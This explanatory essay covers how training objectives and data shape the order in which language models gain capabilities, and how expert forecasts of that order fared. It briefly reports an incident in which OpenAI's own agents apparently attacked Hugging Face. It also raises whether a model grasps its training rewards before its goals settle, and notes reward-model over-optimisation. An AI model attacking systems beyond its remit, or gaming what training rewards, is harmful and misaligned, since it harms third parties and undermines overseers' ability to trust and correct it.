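# The order in which language models acquire capabilities, and how training objectives shape it

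## How capabilities are trained and how their order is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training turns a network that produces gibberish into one that can translate, write programs and argue a case. Some of these abilities appear after a tiny fraction of the training, some near its end, and others only in larger models or after a different kind of training. The order matters to anyone who has to prepare for an ability in advance, and it does not reliably follow what people find easy or hard.

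### From predicting text to earning rewards

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network reads a passage from a large body of text, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and receives a penalty, called the loss, based on the probability it gave the actual next token. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) expresses this penalty as surprisal, −log₂ P(token). A token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a blind guess among the 50,000 tokens in the paper's vocabulary has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the loss on those tokens. This objective doesn't directly reward truth, usefulness or arithmetic, so a model improves at arithmetic during pretraining only as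 far as arithmetic helps it predict text.

Researchers track how capabilities develop by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints in each of five runs of a small model with 124 million parameters. After 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of what the models produced was "the", a comma or a full stop. At 33 million tokens they repeated stock phrases such as "of the first", at 330 million they could usually finish a sentence, and by 33 billion they could keep several sentences coherent. The average loss fell smoothly throughout, even though the loss on individual tokens often jumped or dropped. A loss curve is therefore a poor guide to the order in which models acquire skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation.

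Pretraining produces a base model, which tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example of a base model that might continue "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to change this behavior.

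Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on examples of the desired output, and the loss often counts only the response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. This stage rewards matching the demonstrator's words token by token, so a correct answer in quite different words earns no credit.

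Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole responses instead. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare several outputs for the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The language model then wrote fresh responses, the reward model gave each one a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the parameters towards responses with higher numbers. Lambert gives the usual objective, which in simplified form is to maximise

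average reward − β × D(current model, starting model),

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they were before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The reward thus goes to text that a network predicts people will like. That is a stand-in for quality, and if training pushes on it too hard the model drifts towards whatever the stand-in gets wrong. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model straight from pairs of better and worse responses.

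When a program can check an answer, developers don't need a model of human preferences to score it. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe their rewards in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the team tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed and rewarding only programs that passed every test. For instructions with explicit constraints, the response earns 1 only if it meets every constraint. General chat has no such check, so another language model grades the response between 0 and 1, which makes this part of the training similar to RLHF.

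RLVR does not take into account how the model reached its answer. It gives each attempt a single numerical reward at the end, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this number carries no information about where a failed attempt went wrong. Common versions of the method compare several attempts at the same problem. If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the algorithm makes each correct attempt more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as a critical failure. Learning therefore depends heavily on the model's support for a problem, which is the chance that, before reinforcement learning begins, it produces a complete correct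 solution within a feasible number of attempts.

The stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and added a stage on long documents before post-training began. The reinforcement learning of their reasoning models used roughly 105,000 prompts. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous, used about 5% of its computation for post-training, though he expects that share to grow at the leading laboratories and reports that it already has. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage, so even their "base" model had been trained on the kind of text that post-training uses.

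### Having a capability and showing it

Here, a capability is a kind of task that a model can do when properly prompted, as distinct from what it tends to do unprompted. In an example from Lambert, two models correctly complete the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", but only one gives the answer in a form that a user would want. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush and then continues with governors, gambling law and calendar trivia, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

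The InstructGPT results give a rough estimate of how much a prompt alone can do. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples of good behaviour. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Preference is not the same as ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap was due to ability.

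*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or direct intervention in the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Averaging matters because a model can fail a question for reasons other than lacking the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question and a fault in the program that reads the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how a base model reads out information it already represents.

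If a model succeeds repeatedly under one fair prompt, that is decent evidence that it has the capability, but a failure under the same prompt could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the prompt is bad.

### Emergence points and repeated attempts

The emergence point of a task is the first moment in training, or the smallest scale, at which a model exceeds a stated accuracy on it. Ranking tasks by their emergence points gives the emergence order. Liu and colleagues tested 91 small tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, and took the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy as the emergence point. They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens. Two tasks that first exceed the threshold at the same checkpoint are tied, even if the model learned one before the other.

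The stated accuracy can be absolute, such as 80% correct, or relative to the model's best accuracy on the task. With a relative threshold of one half, a model that peaks at 10% on a task "acquires" it at 5%, when it is still almost always wrong. Chang and colleagues use a relative threshold for single tokens, defining the age of acquisition as the point where surprisal has fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reaches. The choice of an absolute threshold can also change the order. If one skill climbs early to 60% and stalls while another climbs late to 90%, the first is acquired earlier at a threshold of 50%, but only the second is acquired at 80%. Researchers still dispute whether skills appear suddenly or only seem to when measured with certain scores.

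A capability profile records a model's levels across many capabilities at one time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the older OLMo 2 Instruct 32B scores 49.2 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 37.2 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The newer Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 and 30.9. The newer model scores far higher in mathematics and somewhat lower in recall, so no single number for overall capability would describe the change.

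All of these measures assume that a model either can or cannot do a problem, but sampling makes its answers vary. The standard remedy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show a programming problem that their model, Codex, solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so whether Codex "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts it gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by the probability of success per attempt, with one threshold for practical impossibility, another for reliable success,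 and lucky guesses in between.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 problems with a single attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had p = 0.288, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. They solved fewer because p varied widely between problems and was far below the average for many. Researchers must also estimate p from samples, and Chen and colleagues show that putting this estimate into the formula gives a biased answer. For example, if one of 100 samples is correct, the formula gives 63% for pass@100, even though those 100 attempts did include a correct one. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one success. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number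 of ways to choose b things from a.

### Three clocks

Researchers measure the order in which capabilities appear in three ways. One is to count the tokens a single model has seen in its training run when it acquires each capability. Another is to compare finished models by size or by the computation used to train them. The third is to record the date when a released model could first do something.

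The order in which capabilities appear as models get larger also depends on their training data. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of their problems at the first attempt, while one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters but was trained on much less code, did only about as well as a Codex model with 85 million, roughly thirty times smaller. Ordering capabilities by release date brings in further factors, including budgets, release decisions, and improvements in post-training. In Lambert's example, the Allen Institute raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 between two releases by revising the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

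An invented example with two skills shows how the clocks can give different orders. Writing acrostics (poems whose first letters spell a word) requires a large network, though acrostics are common in the training text. Reading railway timetables requires only a small network, but the relevant text is rare, so any model must train for a long time before it learns the skill. A company trains two models on two trillion tokens each, and the skills emerge at the following points.

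| Model | Acrostics pass 50% at | Timetables pass 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 billion parameters | never | 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Large, 30 billion parameters | 0.2 trillion tokens | 0.6 trillion tokens |

The order in which two capabilities appear can depend on how it is measured, even when every measurement is correct. The large model learns acrostics before timetables, as measured by tokens seen during training. Timetables come first when the order is measured by model size, because the small model finishes training having learned timetables but not acrostics. If the company releases only the large model, the public gets access to both skills on the same day.

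### Three accounts of the order

Researchers offer three broad explanations of what fixes the order. The first is the data and the structure of the skills. Models learn early what is frequent in the text, and they master simple operations before composite tasks that need several of them in sequence. The second emphasises the reward, so that a model first gets good at whatever its training rewards and its sampled attempts sometimes achieve. The third, more sceptical explanation is that much of the apparent order comes from chance, such as the random numbers used to start a run, and from the choice of test and threshold. These explanations differ on whether different models share one order, as they should if similar text fixes it, and on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those already present after pretraining. They also lead to different expectations about particular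 pairs, such as whether persuasion arrives before long-range strategy (making and carrying out plans that span many steps, several domains and long stretches of time), and whether a model understands that it is in training, and what the training rewards, before its own goals have settled. The practical test for all three is how well anyone can predict a model's capability profile before measuring it.

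## Which capabilities were expected first, and which came first

Forecasts are a fair test of how well people understand the order in which capabilities appear. Several forecasts with dates are now old enough to score, at least in part.

### A forecast from June 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 was released. He projected trends in computing power, data and test scores to predict what a language model could do in 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He was less sure of physical skills, and gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model of 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own.

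Steinhardt argued that a 2030 language model would have a different mix of strengths from any person, because evolution shaped people, while models learned from internet text. He thought models would probably be far ahead of people in mathematics and programming by the time they matched them at understanding video. He saw autonomy as the main bottleneck. Models in 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they got stuck, and he guessed that the 2030 model would manage the equivalent of several human working days before someone had to reset or redirect it. In machine learning research, he expected it to run experiments and write them up while people chose the direction and judged the results.

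Mathematical ability came earlier than forecast. Steinhardt cited a median forecast of 2028 from Metaculus, a forecasting website, for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Steinhardt himself gave even odds that, given five theorems picked at random from a combinatorics journal, the 2030 model would solve more of them, and faster, than the median member of a university mathematics faculty. That contest is still hypothetical, but the research-level test scores described below suggest that his odds were cautious.

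Hacking also came well before 2030. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that a swarm of the company's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Coding is harder to score. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure measures how much code Claude wrote, not whether its coding skill is superhuman.

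Autonomy has grown faster than Steinhardt guessed, though it remains a bottleneck. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. Completing half of such tasks is still far from working unattended. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, but *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, a division of labour close to the one Steinhardt described.

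### What AI researchers expected

A much larger set of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 researchers answered questions about general progress and 32 specific tasks. For each task, at least 24 respondents estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. They expected machines to fold laundry in 5.6 years, write good Python code for simple algorithms in 8.2 and assemble any LEGO set in 8.4. They put the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, 33.8 years away, and routinely proving publishable theorems 43.4 years away.

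Levermore (2023) judged that, as of February 2023, AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks on the list. Pairing each of these 10 with each of the other 22 gives 220 pairs in which one task clearly came first. The median forecasts Levermore reports put 105 of these pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order, and tied the remaining 58. Excluding ties, the researchers had the order right about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table shows four of the reversed pairs, with median forecasts in years from 2016.

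| Expected sooner, not achieved by February 2023 | Years | Expected later, achieved by then | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | Sort lists much longer than any in training | 5 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 | Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 10 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 6 | Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 |
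| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 7 | Explain its moves in a computer game | 10 |

Levermore used only the answers to one wording of the question, so some of his medians differ from those in the original paper, which combines two wordings. The expected order within each of the four pairs is the same in both sets of figures.

Some of his verdicts are debatable. He counted high-school essays and amateur-level translation as not achieved, which seems harsh for a judgment made three months after ChatGPT's release. His own 90% range for the number of achieved tasks was 7 to 15. If both tasks count as achieved, the experts put 127 pairs in the right order and reversed 55, which is somewhat better but still a large share wrong. Their forecasts also did little to order the middle of the list, where 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years.

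Levermore found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He also measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they knew something about which areas would progress first. However, that comparison rests on a single shuffle.

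*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, half a year after GPT-4 was released. Compared with the 2022 survey, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11. The researchers still put mathematics near the end. They expected a machine to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems publishable in top journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem in 27. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, perhaps because computer scientists know the difficulties of their own work better than those of an electrician's.

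The wording of the questions also affects the expected order. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. The first group's combined forecast was 2047 and the second's was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In the next survey, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Taken literally, these forecasts mean that machines will do every task better than people more than half a century before they can do every job. The five-year gap between house wiring and theorem proving is small by comparison, especially since different people answered about different tasks.

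### More recent forecasts, and how quickly they aged

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which one of the problems concerns. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) described the papers that followed from the same model and OpenAI's warning that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. If the Navier–Stokes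 claim holds and settles the prize problem, it came 14 years before the deadline, which favours the optimists' 81% over the sceptics' 30%. Mathematics would also have passed house wiring, where nothing comparable is publicly known.

The institute's forecasts of autonomy looked too low within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters estimated the longest task, again in human working time, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters (people with exceptional records in predicting world events). Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability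 advancing?* (May 2026) put the recent doubling time of this measure at 4.2 months, which would give about 6 hours by the end of the year. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot.

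Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and came to a similar view. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies mostly expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated it.

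Many other predictions overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Of the five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true. The failed predictions included AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and radiologists becoming obsolete. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with people overestimating AI in ordinary jobs and underestimating it in competition mathematics.

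### The risks OpenAI tracked and the thresholds it declared

AI developers also make implicit forecasts when they choose which dangers to watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, listed four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". Persuasion was a natural choice, since people had been predicting powerful AI persuasion since at least 2021. OpenAI (2025) still listed it in a February statement.

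OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised on 15 April, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage rules and its monitoring of released models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as risk-relevant under the new framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A capability can therefore be strong and still growing without being on the list. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided AI safety experts.

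OpenAI made its first declaration under the revised framework in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that operates a web browser and other tools, as High in biology. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stated outright that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

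The High levels for biology and cybersecurity measure different things, so the order in which OpenAI declared them doesn't show that biological capabilities came before hacking. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to attacks at scale. The dates of the first two declarations also depend on how much doubt OpenAI was willing to tolerate. Persuasion doesn't appear in the sequence because OpenAI stopped tracking it, so its absence isn't evidence that models became persuasive late. The only comparison within a single field is in cybersecurity, where seven months separated a precautionary High from a declared Critical.

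### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Most of the failed forecasts above were based on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people will be hard for machines. Two tests suggest that this assumption is unreliable. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive puzzle games without instructions, all of which human testers can solve.

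When Epoch launched Tier 4, a mathematics test for specialists, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test in between and cut it to 43 problems. Puzzles that are easy for ordinary people looked much harder for machines. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best leading model scored 0.50%. Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the mathematics test was closer to solved than the puzzles.

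The 62.7%, however, comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to have come from how the model kept track of a long game, rather than from an inability to work out the rules. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, but by the higher score, models solved the easy puzzles in the same month as the hard mathematics.

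Steinhardt attributes the mismatch to differences in how people and models are prepared for tasks. How hard people find a task mostly reflects how well prepared they are for it. Humans evolved over a very long time to see, move and handle objects, so they find these tasks easy and set a high bar for machines, but they did not evolve to do algebraic geometry. Models learn from training data, which is also uneven because text and code are plentiful and robot data is expensive to collect.

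Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, finds it plausible that this mismatch will last for several years around 2030, with AI vastly superhuman in formal subjects such as mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that models can answer questions in quantum physics, which demand more intelligence of a person than most office work does. He thinks confusion, hallucination and a lack of initiative hold the models back. People rarely notice the opposite skills because almost every employee has them.

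Within a single field, how hard tasks are for people still helps predict the order in which models learn to do them. Models solved olympiad problems before research problems in mathematics, for example. METR's time horizon depends on the same pattern, because models tend to fail more often on software tasks that take people longer. Human difficulty is a less reliable guide when comparing different fields, such as mathematics and laundry.

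### What release dates leave out

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the dates of announcements, test results and released models. As the railway-timetable example showed, the order of these dates can differ from the order in which a model learned its skills. For example, a release date cannot show whether a model learned to prove theorems before or after it learned to write exploits.

Commercial decisions also affect the dates. OpenAI published its mathematics papers in October 2026 while the model behind them was still unreleased. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had put off releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Restrictions can also conceal what a released model is able to do. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding* (September 2026) that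 the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. An ordinary user would therefore find the model weak at advanced hacking, even though it is extremely good at it.

A capability also gets a date only if somebody tests for it. No model could pass ARC-AGI-3 before March 2026, because the test hadn't been published. The 2016 respondents were asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had publicly done. Angry Birds, which the respondents expected AI to master early, may lack an early date because laboratories had far more reason to work on code. Some of the 57 reversed pairs may therefore reflect companies' priorities.

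Checkpoints avoid most of these problems, but companies rarely release them for the leading models, so the best evidence about the order of learning comes from smaller, open models.

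## The view that data and composition fix the order

Developers choose a language model's pretraining text, network and training algorithm, but they don't set the order in which it learns skills. The model learns whatever lowers its loss. Many researchers think an order emerges anyway, because some skills lower the loss more than others and some are quicker to learn. They have proposed mechanisms based on how often a skill is needed to predict the text, how simple its underlying pattern is, and which other skills it builds on.

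### How often the text calls for a skill

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow even though particular abilities can appear abruptly. They proposed that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a quantum or not. A quantum might be a single fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness depends on how often a quantum helps predict the text.

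The derivation is short. Rank the skills from most used to least used, and let p_k be the share of predictions that need skill k. Michaud and colleagues assume that these shares follow a power law,

p_k = c × k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off down the list, and c makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a lower value, a, afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

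L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the model still lacks. For large n it is close to the area under the curve c × x^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is (c/α) × n^−α. So

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × (c/α) × n^−α.

The avoidable part of the loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned, with exponent α. In Michaud and colleagues' main artificial test, α was 0.4, so halving the avoidable loss takes about 5.7 times as many skills. For Pythia, a family of open language models, they measured an exponent of about 0.083, which by the same formula means roughly 4,200 times as many. Each late skill lowers the average loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth, even if every skill is learned abruptly.

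To estimate when a network learns each skill, as well as the order, suppose that it learns a skill after training on T examples of it. D tokens of text contain about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the network learns that skill after about T/p_k tokens. If T is 100,000, it learns a skill that appears once every 10,000 tokens after 1 billion tokens, and one that appears once every 10 million tokens after 1 trillion.

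Suppose the developer replaces a tenth of the text with specialist material that uses the rare skill once every 100 tokens and never uses the common one.

| Training text | Common skill used every | It arrives after | Rare skill used every | It arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 million tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| One tenth specialist | 11,100 tokens | 1.1 billion tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |

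In this example, the order would reverse with specialist material making up as little as about 1% of the text. This is a calculation from Michaud and colleagues' threshold, and they did not test it experimentally. Developers do enrich their data in this way. Olmo 3's training, for example, included 100 billion tokens of selected text. On this account, the text determines the order, so anyone who changes the text can change the order, even unintentionally.

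Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The subtasks differed only in which three bits they used and how often they came up, and the most common came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. But learning time grew more slowly than the theory predicted as subtasks became rarer, in proportion to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1. At that rate, a skill 1,000 times rarer takes about 270 times as long to learn, so the rare skill in the example above would arrive after about 270 billion tokens instead of a trillion.

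To find the skills in real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients (the changes that training would make to the parameters). Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. But when the researchers applied the same method to their artificial problem, where they knew the correct exponent to be −1.4, it gave about −1.1, so the method could hardly have distinguished a correct prediction from a moderately wrong one.

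The quantization model also covers network size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills from the list, and skills appear in the same order with increasing size as with increasing training tokens. The earlier invented example of acrostics and timetables broke this assumption, because one skill needed a much larger network than the other. The power law may not be essential, since *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes a rival model in which networks also learn the most useful skills first, but which does not start by assuming power-law frequencies.

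### Strong and simple patterns first

If some patterns are easier to learn than others that are just as common, frequency alone can't determine the order in which a model learns them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how long a network takes to learn a pattern in a case simple enough to solve exactly, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their deep linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another. A single table could produce the same output, but using two changes how the network learns.

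They split the correlation between inputs and desired outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. For one pattern, let v be the weight that carries it into the middle layer and w the weight that carries it out again. The product u = v × w measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and training stops changing it when u = s. With time in suitable units, gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, gives

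dv/dt = w(s − vw) and dw/dt = v(s − vw).

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so while both are near zero almost nothing happens. If the two start equal, the equations combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from a tiny value ε, the network comes within ε of the full strength s after a time of about (1/s) × ln(s/ε). The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is close to inversely proportional to the strength.

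If a strong pattern has s = 4, a weak one has s = 1, and both start at one millionth, the network learns the strong pattern in 3.8 units of time and the weak one in 13.8. When it finishes the strong pattern, it has learned only 0.2% of the weak one. The two skills therefore appear one after the other, with a plateau in between, although the network was training on both from the first step.

A pattern that appears in more training examples is usually stronger, because the correlation adds up over the examples. This gives the quantization model's 1/p rule some support from the mathematics of learning. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also described simulations that started from small random weights. It roughly described a nonlinear network trained on 32 items arranged in a branching tree of categories,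 though they warned that this match probably depends on the problem.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to more types of network. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones. The paper counts a solution as simple if a network with few units could express it. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in an image network, or an attention head (a component that decides which earlier tokens to draw on) in a language model.

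Their explanation uses saddle points, where the loss surface is level but there is still a way down, as at a mountain pass. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best solution a small network can reach is also a level point for a larger one, because the larger network's extra units can be zero or duplicate other units. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and so stay identical, which means a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

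Training from small weights proceeds in stages. At first the network acts as though it had no units, and the loss barely moves. Then one effective unit grows much faster than the rest, and the loss drops to the level a one-unit network could reach. The slope almost vanishes there, and progress stalls again. Eventually a second effective unit starts to outgrow the rest, and the cycle repeats until the network has as many effective units as the task needs.

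In linear networks, the data determine which unit pulls ahead, through the pattern strengths that Saxe and colleagues studied. In a simplified form of attention, the random starting weights determine it. Growth there roughly follows the equation dv/dt = v², so large weights grow disproportionately fast. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the second has only reached 0.08. To check this, Zhang and colleagues made all the pattern strengths equal. Every plateau except the initial one disappeared in linear networks, but the plateaus in the simplified attention network only got shorter. Learning in stages is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the order, because random differences between units can also produce stages.

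Language models seem to start with simple statistics. According to *Position* (2026), their predictions very early in training track how common each word is, and they soon develop a small circuit for predicting a word from the one before. This fits the early checkpoints of Chang and colleagues, where common words came before stock phrases.

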